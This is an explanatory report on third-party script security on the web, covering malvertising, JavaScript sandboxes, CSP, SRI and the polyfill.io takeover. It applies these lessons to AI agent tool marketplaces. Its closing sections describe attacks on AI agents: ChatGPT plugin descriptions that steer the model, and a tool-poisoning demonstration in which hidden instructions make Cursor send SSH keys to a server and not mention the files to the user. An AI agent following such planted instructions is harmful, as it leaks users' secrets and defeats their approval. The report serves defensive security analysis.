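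A reader commenting on Edge's article described a stricter system that accepted only text ads. Staff read every ad, and any change required new approval. Advertisers can't swap an ad after approval under this system, because the site stores the approved text instead of loading it from the advertiser's server. The system also excludes most of what advertisers want to buy, including scripts that tailor ads to each visitor.

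Ad networks had a commercial reason to screen ads, since publishers could switch to a competitor. *Understanding Malvertising Through Ad-Injecting Browser Extensions* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2015) says that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft put a lot of effort into screening. The paper studies another route for malicious ads, browser extensions that insert ads into the pages a user visits without involving the publisher.

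Legal action was difficult because the people behind malicious ads were hard to locate. Consumerist's *Microsoft Goes After Malicious Ad Suppliers* (2009) reports that Microsoft filed five lawsuits over malicious advertising in September 2009. One security company suspected a group in Ukraine of the *Times* attack, but a Microsoft attorney said it was unclear where the people responsible were. In 2014 Google and Yahoo launched a consumer-protection initiative called Trust in Ads. Akin Gump's *Senate Committee Turns Attention to Online Advertising Security* reports that Senator John McCain said the two companies were still not doing enough, but several other senators opposed new legislation.

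None of this kept attackers out. *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising* (2017), a paper from Virus Bulletin's 2016 conference, describes fraudulent advertisers who still persuaded ad platforms to accept them and who recognised and avoided security scanners. Major browsers have since dropped the Java and Flash plugins, which removed the kind of flaw the Yahoo attack relied on, but a fake virus warning doesn't need such a flaw to work.

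Zarras and colleagues proposed that ad networks share a blacklist, so that an attacker rejected by one network could not simply go to another. They also suggested temporarily barring networks from auctions if they deliver malicious ads, which would give each network a reason to care about the ads it passes along.

### Approval and paid placement in tool marketplaces

A marketplace that reviews agent tools faces the same problem as the *Times* when it lists remote MCP servers, because their operators can change the tools after review. An operator can also treat visitors differently, as the 2011 campaign did. A remote server receives the network address of whoever connects, and often the user's account, so it could send harmless descriptions to the marketplace's scanner and altered ones to a few chosen users. Daily scans would not reveal this if the operator recognised the scanner.

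Local servers and skills are easier to review, because a marketplace can keep a copy and give everyone the same files. This works like the text-only ad system, but it fails if the files fetch something from outside. For example, if a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, those instructions can change after review even if the skill's files don't.

Advertising also let attackers pay to reach users without earning anyone's trust. A tool's author normally has to attract users through usefulness or recommendations, which takes time and gives users a chance to notice problems. If a marketplace sold its top positions, an unknown author could skip that stage, and users might take the position as a sign of quality. The marketplace would then need to check the buyer as well as the tool, but it might not know who the buyer is if it filled those positions through an ad network.

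A paid listing would still be less dangerous than the Yahoo ads in one respect, because a person has to decide to install a tool, whereas those ads attacked as soon as the page loaded. This protection disappears when software looks up tools in a registry automatically, which the NSA says some software does. If such software favours the top result, whoever pays for that position is in effect paying to have their code run.

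## Attempts to confine third-party scripts

The simplest way to run a third-party script with less authority than the rest of the page is to load it in a frame, which keeps the origin of the site it came from. From about 2007, companies and researchers also built finer controls that let a script into the page while limiting what it could do there, but most of those controls have since disappeared.

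### Safe subsets and rewriting

*Language-Based Isolation of Untrusted JavaScript* (Maffeis and Taly, 2009) explains why sites often avoided frames. Ads that floated over the rest of the page earned more money, and an ad in a frame can't do that. Facebook wanted outside developers' applications to interact with users' profiles. In both cases, the code had to run inside the page but have access to only part of it.

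Yahoo created ADsafe, a restricted version of JavaScript for advertising. A checker read an ad's code without running it and rejected forbidden features, such as direct references to the page or the function eval, which runs text as code. According to ADsafe's documentation, an approved ad received a special object that let it change its own part of the page. The check did not alter the code, so every ad network in a chain of resales could repeat the check.

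Facebook rewrote third-party applications' JavaScript into a version it called FBJS. If an application referred to `document`, the object that represents the page, Facebook changed the name to something like `a12345_document`, a substitute object that controlled the application's access to the real one. Facebook also inserted checks that ran with the script and blocked less direct routes to the page.

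Maffeis and Taly tried to prove mathematically that both systems worked, and found security flaws in each. An FBJS application could reach the internal object that held Facebook's checking functions and replace a check with one that approved everything. It could then control the whole page and read the visitor's cookies. Facebook fixed the problem within 24 hours of their report.

ADsafe's flaw was harder to fix because it depended on the pages around the ads. JavaScript lets a page add a function to every string of text, and an ad on that page can then call it. The very common library prototype.js added a function that ran the string as code. ADsafe responded by telling sites not to add functions that would let an ad escape its restrictions.

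*Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* (Finifter, Weinberger and Barth, 2010) examined 90 of the 100 most popular US sites and found that 33 had at least one function that an ADsafe-approved ad could have used to take over the page. On people.com, it was a short function for getting the last few characters of a string. The study included sites whether or not they used ADsafe, so the 33 are sites that would have had to fix their own code before they could safely show ADsafe-approved ads. The paper proposed a stricter rule, under which an ad could use only names that began with its own prefix, unless the site granted it others.

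Google's Caja, like FBJS, rewrote scripts. Its designers wanted scripts to have only the powers the page gave them, so Caja added a check wherever a script read or changed an object's property. Yahoo used Caja to protect its application platform, as Willison notes in *Yahoo, Caja, OpenSocial*.

The checks could slow scripts considerably. Finifter and colleagues timed two versions of Caja on a test that did little except read properties. The version that accepted more of the JavaScript language took about 16 times as long as unmodified code, while the more restrictive version took about 20% longer. Real pages also do other work, so they would have slowed down less, but developers still had to choose between rewriting their scripts for the faster version and accepting the slower one.

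### Policies enforced while a script runs

*ConScript* (Meyerovich and Livshits, 2010) modified the browser instead of the scripts. The page supplied a policy, and the browser enforced it on the code the page included. One example policy let scripts use eval to unpack data in JSON, a common text format, but not to run other code.

AdJail, also from 2010, loaded an ad into a separate "shadow" page that contained only the parts of the real page the ad was allowed to see. As Nikiforakis and colleagues describe it, AdJail copied the ad's changes from the shadow page to the real page if they complied with the site's policy, and passed the visitor's clicks back in the same way.

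*Sandboxing JavaScript*, by Desmet, Nikiforakis and Van Acker, lists a practical obstacle for each family of designs. Safe subsets could not run existing scripts. ConScript and similar systems needed changes to browsers, which a site's developer could not make. Server-side rewriting required a provider's script to pass through another server before reaching the visitor. No major browser adopted ConScript, and AdJail remained a research project.

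### Why permissions cannot identify a hostile script

Someone also had to decide what each script was allowed to do. The simplest policies allow or forbid access to a whole resource, such as cookies. To test whether such policies would be enough, Nikiforakis and colleagues recorded what the 100 most widely included scripts did.

A proxy between the browser and the internet added monitoring code to every page. When a page used a sensitive function, this code examined the chain of calls that led to it and attributed the action to every third-party script in the chain. The table's last two columns give examples of how an honest script and a hostile one might use the same permission.

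| Action | Scripts out of 100 | Honest use | Hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cookies | 41 | Recognising a returning visitor | Stealing a login |
| Calling document.write, which inserts content into the page | 36 | Showing an ad | Showing a fake login form |
| Writing cookies | 30 | Labelling a new visitor | Replacing the site's own settings |
| Using eval | 28 | Unpacking data | Running code fetched from an attacker |
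| Requesting data in the background | 14 | Updating the page | Sending stolen data away |

These counts are minimums, because the scripts may have done other things in situations that never arose during the test. ADsafe's checker would have rejected many of these scripts as written, since it forbade eval and direct access to the page.

A policy that forbade reading cookies would have interfered with at least 41 of the 100 scripts, but allowing scripts to read cookies would have given an attacker the same access. Suppose an analytics script reads a cookie to recognise returning visitors, and an attacker replaces that script with one that copies the cookie keeping the visitor logged in. A policy that controls only access to cookies can't block the attacker's script without also blocking the analytics script. A site can make its login cookie unreadable to scripts, but a hostile script could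 still record what the visitor types.

A finer policy could allow the script to read only its own tracking cookie, but the site's developer would have to know which cookie that was and revise the policy whenever the provider made a relevant change to the script. Nikiforakis and colleagues considered generating policies automatically, but found that analyzing a script without running it misses code it loads later, while monitoring a test run misses anything the script doesn't do during the test. Even a complete record of what a script accesses does not easily reveal why it needs that access.

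*WebPol*, a later proposal, argues that browsers control whether a script can access data, when the real concern is whether it leaks the data. Leaks are a better target for a policy, but someone still has to decide which data may leave, because legitimate analytics scripts also send data to their providers. An agent tool with permission to read and send e-mail raises the same problem, because a malicious tool would need the same permissions to steal data.

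### Content Security Policy

Major browsers did adopt Content Security Policy (CSP), which controls where scripts come from and mostly leaves aside what they do. A site sends the browser a rule such as this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://cdn.example
```

The browser then runs scripts only from the site's own origin and from cdn.example. It also refuses inline scripts, which are written directly into the page's HTML, unless the rule contains the keyword "unsafe-inline".

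CSP's main purpose is to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker exploits a flaw in a site to insert a script into its pages. It also offers some protection against developers' mistakes. Nikiforakis and colleagues point out that it would block a script from a misspelled address, unless the developer had misspelled it the same way in the policy.

But CSP does not block malicious scripts from a permitted host. The browser checks the address a script comes from, so an attacker who controls cdn.example can send a hostile script from the permitted address. The script then runs with the page's full authority. Detecting a change to the file requires a different check, Subresource Integrity.

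CSP can also restrict other things, including where a page sends its forms. But according to *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016), attackers who can run scripts in a page can get around all of these other restrictions, including any meant to stop a script from sending data away.

Most policies did not achieve CSP's main purpose either. Weichselbaum and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found policies on 1.68 million hosts, of which only 26,011 were distinct. An attacker who could already insert HTML into a page could have bypassed 94.7% of these distinct policies and run a script.

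The most common weakness was the keyword "unsafe-inline". Of the policies meant to stop injected scripts, 88% included it without the safeguards that would have cancelled it. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that many sites would have had to rewrite large parts of their code to do without it. They also tested 2,437 stricter policies, which avoided the keyword and did not permit scripts from arbitrary hosts. The researchers could still bypass 51% of these, mostly because of the hosts the policies permitted.

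A permitted host can be unsafe even if its owner is honest and no attacker has broken in. For developers' convenience, some hosts let whoever requests a script choose the function it calls, which means an attacker can choose one too. Other hosts offer AngularJS, a library that runs expressions it finds in the page, including any that an attacker has inserted.

Of the 15 domains that policies most often permitted for scripts, 14 had features that an attacker could use to bypass the policy, although two of them were exploitable only if the policy also allowed eval. Google, where all the researchers worked, owned nine of the 14. The median policy permitted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass about 95% of policies of that length. To prevent this, a developer would have had to check every permitted host for features that were harmless in ordinary use but could be exploited.

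Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing lists of hosts with nonces. A nonce is a random value that the site generates for a single use and puts in both the policy and the script tags it trusts. An attacker who inserts a script tag doesn't know the value, so the browser refuses to run the script.

Trusted scripts often load other scripts, which would lack the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed the keyword "strict-dynamic", which makes a browser also accept scripts that trusted scripts add and ignore the list of permitted hosts. Google Maps Activities had needed five major changes to its list in 2015, and the list still included an unsafe address. After the service switched to nonces and "strict-dynamic", its policy had needed no further changes by the time of the paper.

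This made CSP better at stopping injected scripts, but it relies on implicit trust. If a site gives an advertising script a nonce, that script can load code from any company. The site can limit this by sending a second policy that lists permitted hosts, since browsers require a script to satisfy both policies, but its developers must then maintain a list again.

By 2025, 21.9% of sites sent a CSP header, up from 18.5% a year earlier, according to the *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac. Many of these headers did not restrict scripts. The most common instructions made browsers use encrypted connections or controlled which other sites could display the page in a frame. Of the rules that covered scripts, 92% contained "unsafe-inline" and 77% allowed eval.

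The 92% figure somewhat overstates how many rules allowed inline scripts. Browsers that support nonces ignore "unsafe-inline" if the rule also has a nonce, and "strict-dynamic" has the same effect. About 20% of the rules had nonces and 10% had "strict-dynamic". Even if every rule with a nonce also contained "unsafe-inline", roughly 70% would still have allowed inline scripts. Nonces have become much more common since the 2016 study, in which fewer than 1% of policies used them.

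### Why frames lasted

Facebook moved its applications back into frames. In March 2011 it stopped accepting new applications written in FBML, the markup language that went with FBJS. Facebook explained in *Platform Updates* that developers could now use the same HTML, CSS and JavaScript as on any other website, but did not mention security. The old applications stopped working in June 2012 (Ladhani, 2012, *Platform Updates*), and Facebook planned to remove the last of the system that supported them that July.

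Google made a similar change in Apps Script, a service for writing small programs that work with Google Docs and Sheets. Google had used Caja to confine these programs' interfaces, but it added a frame-based mode in December 2014 and moved all scripts to that mode by July 2016. According to Google's *Enum SandboxMode*, the frame mode was the fastest and had far fewer restrictions.

Google wrote on Caja's project page that nobody had kept it up to date with security research, and that its engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Google archived the project in January 2021, but some of the work survives in JavaScript. *Google Caja*, an account by one of the project's engineers, credits a Caja designer with getting Object.freeze, a function that makes an object unchangeable, into the language. Others have continued the project's approach in Hardened JavaScript,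 which the company Agoric has funded for blockchain programs.

Frames were easier to adopt because developers could use their existing code and the browser already enforced the boundary between origins. Nobody had to write a list of permitted actions for each script or update that list when the script changed.

Frames work best for content that needs little from the page around it. An ordinary banner ad suits a frame because it needs only a rectangle and a link. Many payment companies also supply the card form as a frame from their own origin, so the shop's page and the other scripts on it can't read what the customer types. The frame only has to notify the shop of the payment. A hostile script on the shop's page could still cover the frame with a fake form.

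Analytics scripts, however, have to observe what visitors do across the page, which they could not do from a frame from another origin. The finer controls were meant for scripts like these, as well as for floating ads and Facebook's old applications. Facebook solved its problem by giving applications less contact with the page. Sites that wanted an analytics company's full service generally kept loading its script with full authority, partly for economic reasons.

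A site can limit a frame further with the sandbox attribute:

```html
<iframe src="https://ads.example/banner"
        sandbox="allow-scripts"></iframe>
```

By default, a sandboxed frame can't run scripts, open new windows or redirect the whole tab. The site then restores the permissions the content needs, in this case only permission to run scripts. HTTP Archive found that use of the sandbox attribute rose from 20.0% in 2024 to 22.7% in 2025. About 98% of the sandboxed frames could run scripts, and a similar share kept their own origin.

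Those two permissions are less risky than they appear from the percentages. An ad that runs scripts and keeps its advertiser's origin can't read the page, and the sandbox can still stop it from redirecting the tab. The combination is dangerous if the framed content comes from the page's own origin, because its scripts can reach the page and remove the sandbox.

An agent's currency converter should be about as easy to isolate as a payment form. A tool that sorts a user's mail should be harder to isolate because it needs access to the mail, much as an analytics script needs access to the page.

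## Compromised script hosts and integrity checks

A script that needs access to the whole page can't go in a frame, and Content Security Policy (CSP) does not check what a permitted host sends. The site therefore depends on the host to keep sending safe code. Attackers have repeatedly exploited this dependence by altering a file at its source, and in 2024 a company exploited it by buying a script host.

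### Altered files, 2011 to 2018

qTip2 is a small add-on for the jQuery library that displays pop-up hints. On December 8, 2011, attackers broke into the domain that distributed it. Nikiforakis and colleagues report that they got in through a flaw in WordPress, the publishing software the domain used, and modified the library. The domain distributed the malicious version for 33 days. The attackers did not have to break into any of the sites that used qTip2, some of which were probably much better defended than a volunteer project's website.

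Three larger cases followed in 2018. In February, an attacker altered Browsealoud, a script from the company Texthelp that reads web pages aloud. For about four hours, the altered script mined cryptocurrency on the computers of people visiting more than 4,000 sites, including that of the UK's data protection regulator. Texthelp then took the service offline.

Ticketmaster's breach lasted from February to June. Attackers modified a chat script that the company Inbenta had written for Ticketmaster and hosted on its own server. Ticketmaster had placed the script on its payment page, so the modified version could copy customers' card details. The UK regulator later estimated that the breach may have affected 9.4 million customers across Europe.

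In the attack on British Airways, the attackers entered the airline's network with a supplier's login and changed a script on its own site. For about two weeks in August and September, the script sent customers' payment details to a domain that resembled the airline's. *An Empirical Study of the Use of Integrity Verification Mechanisms* (Chapuis, Omolola and colleagues, 2020) cites the attack as a case of an altered third-party file, but it did not involve a third-party host.

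### The sale of polyfill.io

A polyfill is code that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. Andrew Betts created polyfill.io at the *Financial Times* in 2014. A site needed only one script tag, and the service sent each browser the polyfills it required. Willison (2024), in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites*, explains that so many developers used the hosted service because doing this required a CDN that could vary its output by browser.

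On February 24, 2024, the Chinese CDN company Funnull acquired the domain and the project's GitHub account, according to Security Boulevard's *More than 100K sites impacted by Polyfill supply chain attack* (2024). Funnull gained control without a break-in. Betts, who said he had never owned the domain or influenced its sale, urged sites to remove the script. He added that modern browsers no longer needed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Hits Over 100k Websites*. Within a week, Cloudflare offered its own copy of the service. Developers could simply replace the old address with the new one, according to Cloudflare's *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs*.

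The service then seems to have worked normally for more than three months. Techzine's *Cloudflare redirects all Pollyfill.io links on its customers’ sites to secure mirror* dates the malicious code to June 8. A site owner who read Betts's warning in February and watched for trouble would have found none until then.

Even in June, most checks would have found nothing. The server examined each request and sent the malicious code only to certain mobile devices, according to Akamai's *Polyfill supply chain attack*. Other devices received the usual polyfills, or an empty response if the browser was modern. The malicious code then checked the device again, along with the local time and the page that had loaded it. WA SOC's *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a Western Australian government advisory, adds that the code stayed inactive if it detected a site administrator and waited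 if it found an analytics service.

Visitors who passed these tests were redirected to betting or pornography sites through googie-anaiytics.com, a misspelling of Google Analytics. The attackers behind the 2011 ad campaign filtered their victims similarly, but they had to keep buying ad space, while Funnull could already run code on every site that used polyfill.io.

The security company Sansec published its findings on June 25. Akamai and Cloudflare also sell protection against such attacks, but both had evidence from their own monitoring. Three companies then limited the damage:

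- Google warned advertisers whose sites loaded the script, and said it would block ads for infected sites.
- Cloudflare (2024) began rewriting polyfill.io links on sites that used its network, so that they pointed to its own copy.
- Namecheap, the domain's registrar, put the domain on hold on June 27, according to an update in Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024).

Namecheap's decision protected every site at once, including those whose owners had not heard of the attack. If Techzine's date is right, the malicious code had been available for up to 19 days.

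Independent analysis of the captured code found only that it redirected visitors, according to *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) by cside, a company that sells script monitoring. But the attack may have done more, because the server could have sent a few selected visitors a different version that researchers never saw.

Fake trading apps also used Funnull's network, and the security firm Silent Push came across the company in 2022 while investigating them, according to the firm's *Unveiling Triad Nexus* (2024). The US government sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, in May 2025, mainly for supplying infrastructure to investment scams. Victims in the United States had reported losing more than $200 million to these scams, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*. In the same announcement, the Treasury also accuses Funnull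 of buying "a repository of code used by web developers" in 2024 and altering it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. This description fits polyfill.io, though the announcement does not name it.

Agent tools can change owners just as quietly. A buyer could take over a plugin along with its name, good reviews and existing users, then send those users a harmful update. The buyer of a remote MCP server could change what it does without sending users an update.

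### Why the counts differ

Sansec reported that the attack had hit more than 100,000 sites, and many news reports repeated the number. Researchers had searched for the script's address with PublicWWW, a search engine for web page code. cside says that PublicWWW shows at most 100,000 results by default, and that cside found more than 490,000 websites when it searched beyond this limit. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 384,773 hosts on July 2.

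The limit explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. SecurityWeek's figure of 110,000 is above the limit. The counts also use different units, since one website can have several hosts. cside benefits if people think the attack was large, but the Censys figure supports its claim that 100,000 was far too low.

These numbers count places where the script's address appeared, not people the attack redirected. The script attacked only some mobile visitors, and by July 2 the domain had been on hold for five days.

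In May 2026, PublicWWW still listed 61,593 pages with the address. If the domain became available again, its next owner could run code on any of them that still loaded the script. Nikiforakis and colleagues found the same problem with abandoned hosts in 2012, on a much smaller scale.

### How Subresource Integrity works

Encryption would not have prevented any of these attacks. It assures the browser that it is talking to the right server, but the right server was sending the wrong file. Subresource Integrity (SRI), which became a web standard in 2016, checks the file itself. Under the current draft of the standard, W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a developer adds an "integrity" value to the script tag (shortened in this example):

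```html
<script src="https://cdn.example/library.js"
        integrity="sha384-mB7w...x4Tq"
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

The check works as follows:

1. The developer inspects the file and computes its hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
2. The developer writes the hash into the script tag, after the name of the method used to compute it (here, "sha384").
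3. When someone visits the page, the browser downloads the file and computes the hash again.
4. If the two hashes match, the browser runs the file. Otherwise it refuses, and the page can respond by loading a backup copy from another server.

The last line of the tag makes the browser request the file along with the provider's permission for the site to read its contents. SRI does not work without that permission.

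A developer can list several hashes computed with the same method, and the browser will accept a file that matches any of them. This lets a site approve two versions of a library during an update.

How much SRI would have helped depends on what the attacker controlled:

| Case | What the attacker or new owner changed | Effect of a correct hash in the page |
|---|---|---|
| qTip2 | A library file at its source | Blocks the altered file |
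| Browsealoud | A script on Texthelp's host | Blocks the altered script, but also every honest update until the site approves it |
| Ticketmaster | A script on Inbenta's host | The same as for Browsealoud |
| British Airways | A script on the airline's own site | Blocks the altered script, unless the attacker can also change the page that contains the hash |
| polyfill.io | The server's answers to selected visitors | Blocks the malicious answers, along with most of the honest ones |

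SRI did not yet exist at the time of the qTip2 attack. Even if it had, a developer who first computed the hash during those 33 days would have approved the malicious version, because a hash can only confirm that a file has not changed since it was approved, not that it was safe to approve.

polyfill.io did not suit SRI because it sent different code to different browsers. A hash of the version for one browser would have blocked the version for another. In principle, a site could have listed a hash for every version, but it would have had to collect them all and replace them whenever the service changed its code. As cside points out, varying the response does not get around SRI. It only makes SRI impractical.

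Some CDNs create a similar problem by offering an address that always leads to a library's latest version. *Insecure Ingredients?* (2025) notes that developers have to choose between such addresses and SRI, since each new version has a new hash.

The same distinction applies to agent tools. A skill's own files, or the package for a local MCP server, can stay fixed, so a client can check them against a hash. A remote server produces a new answer for each request. A client could record the hash of the tool descriptions the user approved, but it could not check the code running on the server.

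### Scripts that load other scripts

A hash covers only the file named in the tag. Drakonakis and colleagues (2025) note that third-party scripts can load additional scripts, and the browser checks those only if the first script supplies hashes for them. Suppose a site includes an unchanging loader with a correct hash, and the loader fetches an advertising script without one. The loader will pass the browser's check every time, no matter what the advertising script contains.

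The first script can also defeat an integrity check by getting the hash from the same server as the script being checked. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2023) describes an example in Browsealoud, found several years after the 2018 attack. On the websites of the City University of New York and the Swedish municipality of Borlänge, a small Browsealoud script requested the main script's hash from Browsealoud's own server, then used that hash when loading the main script. An attacker who controlled the server could have replaced both the script and the hash.

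A loader can safely load another script if its code contains that script's hash and the page checks the loader against a hash too. A change to either file then fails a check, but this also means the provider can't update either one until the site's developer approves a new loader.

### How often scripts change

SRI and the older method of serving one's own copy of a script both require the developer to approve every update, so they take more work when scripts change often.

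Nikiforakis and colleagues measured this for the 1,000 most commonly included scripts in their 2012 study, 803 of which they could still download. They fetched each script three times within an hour and set aside the 3.99% that were different every time, usually because they contained something like a date or a random number. Over the following week, 10.21% of the remaining scripts changed. About 7% changed once, and 3% changed more than once.

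The researchers concluded that checking the changes by hand once a week was an acceptable burden. A developer with ten such scripts would have about one change a week to review. That seems manageable for a company with a security team, but less so for someone who runs a small shop, especially since providers often compress their code, which makes it hard to read.

Ruohonen, Salovaara and Leppänen (2018), in *On the Integrity of Cross-Origin JavaScripts*, followed more than 35,000 scripts for ten days and also found that changes were relatively common. In a longer test, So and colleagues visited pages on about 44,500 domains every day for 77 days, from December 2021 to February 2022, and recorded nearly six million third-party scripts.

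Of the 223,515 scripts that So and colleagues saw every day, 27% never changed and 16% changed daily. About 62% changed too often to pass a check that required them to stay the same for eight days. The 2012 figure was much lower, at 10.21%, but the two studies counted differently. The newer study counted a script again for each site that loaded it, so one popular script that changed often could add thousands to the total. It also included constantly changing scripts of the kind the earlier study excluded.

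Many of the daily changes reflected differences between requests rather than ordinary updates. When So and colleagues repeated each request twice with a simple program instead of a browser, only 18% of the scripts that changed daily were consistent. About 41% appeared to differ between the browser and the program, and 68% differed on all three requests. (Some scripts fell into both groups because different pages had requested them.) Serving different code to different visitors, as polyfill.io did, was therefore quite common among these scripts.

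A more tolerant check might ignore changes to a script's data and examine only its code. In a sample of scripts that changed daily but gave consistent answers, an average of 59% changed only their data from one day to the next, while 32% changed their code. But ignoring data would be risky. Google Tag Manager, which loads other scripts for a site, keeps its settings as data, and changing them can change what it loads. According to So and colleagues, a browser can't distinguish harmless changes from malicious ones without further information. They proposed that developers describe in advance how their scripts will change.

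The study also examined whether sites could protect themselves completely against individual providers. A site that checks four of a provider's five scripts is exposed to that provider through the fifth. About 44% of providers served only scripts that never changed, 24% served only changing ones, and 32% served both. At least 31% of sites loaded a script that changed every day, and 98% loaded one that changed at some point. The share of sites that would have trouble relying on hashes alone lies between those two figures.

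Freezing a script also delays security fixes, because the site must approve every change. Lauinger and colleagues found that many sites were already using libraries with known flaws. Developers who use SRI or local copies accept a greater risk from old flaws in exchange for protection against a hostile update.

### Who uses SRI

Chapuis and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for script and stylesheet tags with hashes. They found such tags on less than 1% of pages in October 2017 and on 3.40% in September 2019. Pages that used SRI had hashes on an average of only 1.79 out of 41.61 files.

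Most developers seem to have copied the hashes along with the rest of the tag. jQuery and Bootstrap, two popular libraries, publish ready-made tags that include a hash. The two libraries used different methods to compute their hashes, and at least 86% of the tags for each library used that library's method. Advertising and analytics companies generally did not offer hashes, because they wanted to update their scripts without asking every customer to change a page.

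Chapuis and colleagues also surveyed 227 web developers. When asked how to protect a site that loads files from another server, 31% named SRI or described something like it. A browser ignores an invalid hash, such as one with a misspelled method name, and loads the file, but 72.5% of the 149 respondents who said they knew or used SRI believed the browser would refuse it. The researchers had sent about 28,500 invitations, so the respondents may have been more interested in their work than the average developer, and knowledge of SRI among developers in general may be lower.

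By 2025, HTTP Archive found SRI on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages, both up about 2.5 percentage points in a year. But the median share of a page's scripts that had a hash fell from 3.23% to 2.82%. This median must cover only pages that use SRI, because the median for all pages would be zero.

The real growth was somewhat smaller than the jump from 3.40% to 25.9% suggests, because Chapuis and colleagues measured differently. They read the pages' HTML without running the scripts, so they missed any tags those scripts would have added, and they included many less prominent pages.

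A few companies also strongly influence the results. In 2025, about 35% of the scripts with hashes came from gstatic.com, a Google domain. Shopify's CDN supplied more than a fifth of them in 2022. In 2024, HTTP Archive reported that the CDN had dropped off the list of top hosts because Shopify had switched to a similar check built into a different browser feature. Much of the growth may therefore reflect a few providers' decisions, with little change in how carefully site owners choose scripts.

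Some sites that used SRI used it badly. On one day of So and colleagues' study, 8,911 domains had at least one hash. On average, each fully checked the scripts of about one provider and checked none of the scripts from 15 others. About a fifth did not fully check any provider's scripts. A few sites used the correct hash for a script on some pages and a wrong or empty one on others. A wrong hash stops the script from working, and an empty one switches off the check. Some of these mistakes lasted for months.

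### Requiring a hash for every script

With SRI alone, a script goes unchecked if a developer forgets to add its hash. Browsers once supported a CSP instruction that made them reject scripts without a hash, but Chapuis and colleagues found it on only 0.02% of the pages that used SRI, and browsers were already dropping it. The researchers wanted browsers to keep it because it let a site's administrators require hashes that individual developers might forget.

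A newer header, Integrity-Policy, revives the idea. Helme, in *Integrity Policy*, welcomed it as a working browser standard for monitoring and enforcing SRI. A site sends this line with a page:

```
Integrity-Policy: blocked-destinations=(script)
```

The browser then blocks every external script that doesn't come with a usable hash. Under W3C's rules, this includes scripts that other scripts add to the page, and an invalid hash counts as missing. The header guards against a mistake that most of the surveyed developers who knew of SRI would have made. It would not have fixed Browsealoud's mistake, because the browser checks that the page supplies a hash but not where the hash came from.

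A site can first send a report-only version of the header, which makes the browser report the scripts it would have blocked but still run them. On many sites, these scripts will include advertising and analytics code that changes too often to match a fixed hash. The draft has no way to exempt a particular provider, so these sites would have to remove the scripts or leave the header off the pages that load them.

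The header is more practical on pages that need few outside scripts, such as payment pages. On Ticketmaster's payment page, it would have blocked the chat script until someone approved a specific version, which might have prompted the company to ask why the page needed it.

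## The first agent plugins and attacks on them, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023, so that the chatbot could look up current information and use other companies' services. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that it designed them "with safety as a core principle". The first 12 outside plugins included ones from Expedia and Slack, and users had to join a waiting list, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023). Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner had 268 plugins to examine by June 6, 2023, for *LLM Platform Security* (2023).

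### ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs

A plugin's code ran on its developer's server. OpenAI received only text files, which listed the plugin's functions and described it twice, once for users and once for the model. The two descriptions did not have to match. For example, the shopping plugin Tira was described to users as selling beauty products, but the model's description left this out, so ChatGPT also sent it requests for groceries.

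OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, reportedly with a single reviewer for the whole store. It banned plugins from putting instructions to ChatGPT in their responses and said it would remove any that changed after approval. Iqbal and colleagues still found listed plugins that broke the rules. One returned a field labelled "instructions", and another asked users for money, although OpenAI did not allow plugins to charge.

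Plugins had almost no isolation from one another, because ChatGPT loaded the descriptions of all enabled plugins into the same conversation. The researchers tested what this allowed:

- AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, instructed ChatGPT to reply only in English. With the plugin enabled but unused, ChatGPT answered a question in Urdu in English, and continued to use English for the rest of the session.
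- Expedia's description said that ChatGPT should always use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers also enabled two competitors, ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking which one they preferred.
- PDF Exporter, which saved conversations as documents, received login details that the user had typed earlier in the conversation.

The store also listed two plugins called Upskillr, with identical code but different hosts. The researchers could not tell whether the second was malicious because its server did not respond.

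None of these cases was a confirmed attack. Expedia presumably wanted more customers, and AMZPRO's author may have preferred English. But a hostile developer could have used the same mechanism to give ChatGPT worse instructions. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. One plugin's developer had separately reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI had not fixed it.

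Iqbal and colleagues suggested that OpenAI host the plugins' code so that it could review every update. They also proposed running each plugin in its own sandbox and passing information between sandboxes through a defined channel, much as web pages exchange messages with frames.

Plugins never became popular enough to make an attractive target. *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* (Willison, June 2023) cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plugins had not yet found a market. OpenAI replaced them with GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users could publish, and opened a store for these in January 2024. Human reviewers and automated tools checked submissions. A GPT could call outside services through "Actions", which were similar in structure to plugins. But the GPT's author chose the Actions, so a typical conversation no longer combined plugins from unrelated developers.

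MCP brought that combination back after its launch in November 2024. It was a protocol rather than a store, so users could connect to a server without anyone having to approve it first. One client could load tools from many servers into the same context, and each client's developer decided whether and how to separate them.

### Poisoned descriptions and rug pulls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed how a hostile server could use tool descriptions to steal private files. The company built a tool that appeared to add two numbers, but its description also contained instructions to read two private files and copy them into an extra input called a "sidenote". One file was the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The other held settings for the coding agent Cursor, which often include passwords for other services.

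When a user asked Cursor for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server. This attack, called tool poisoning, worked even though the user had to approve the call. The approval window showed the tool's name but hid most of the input, including the key. The tool's description also included instructions to explain the arithmetic and not mention the files.

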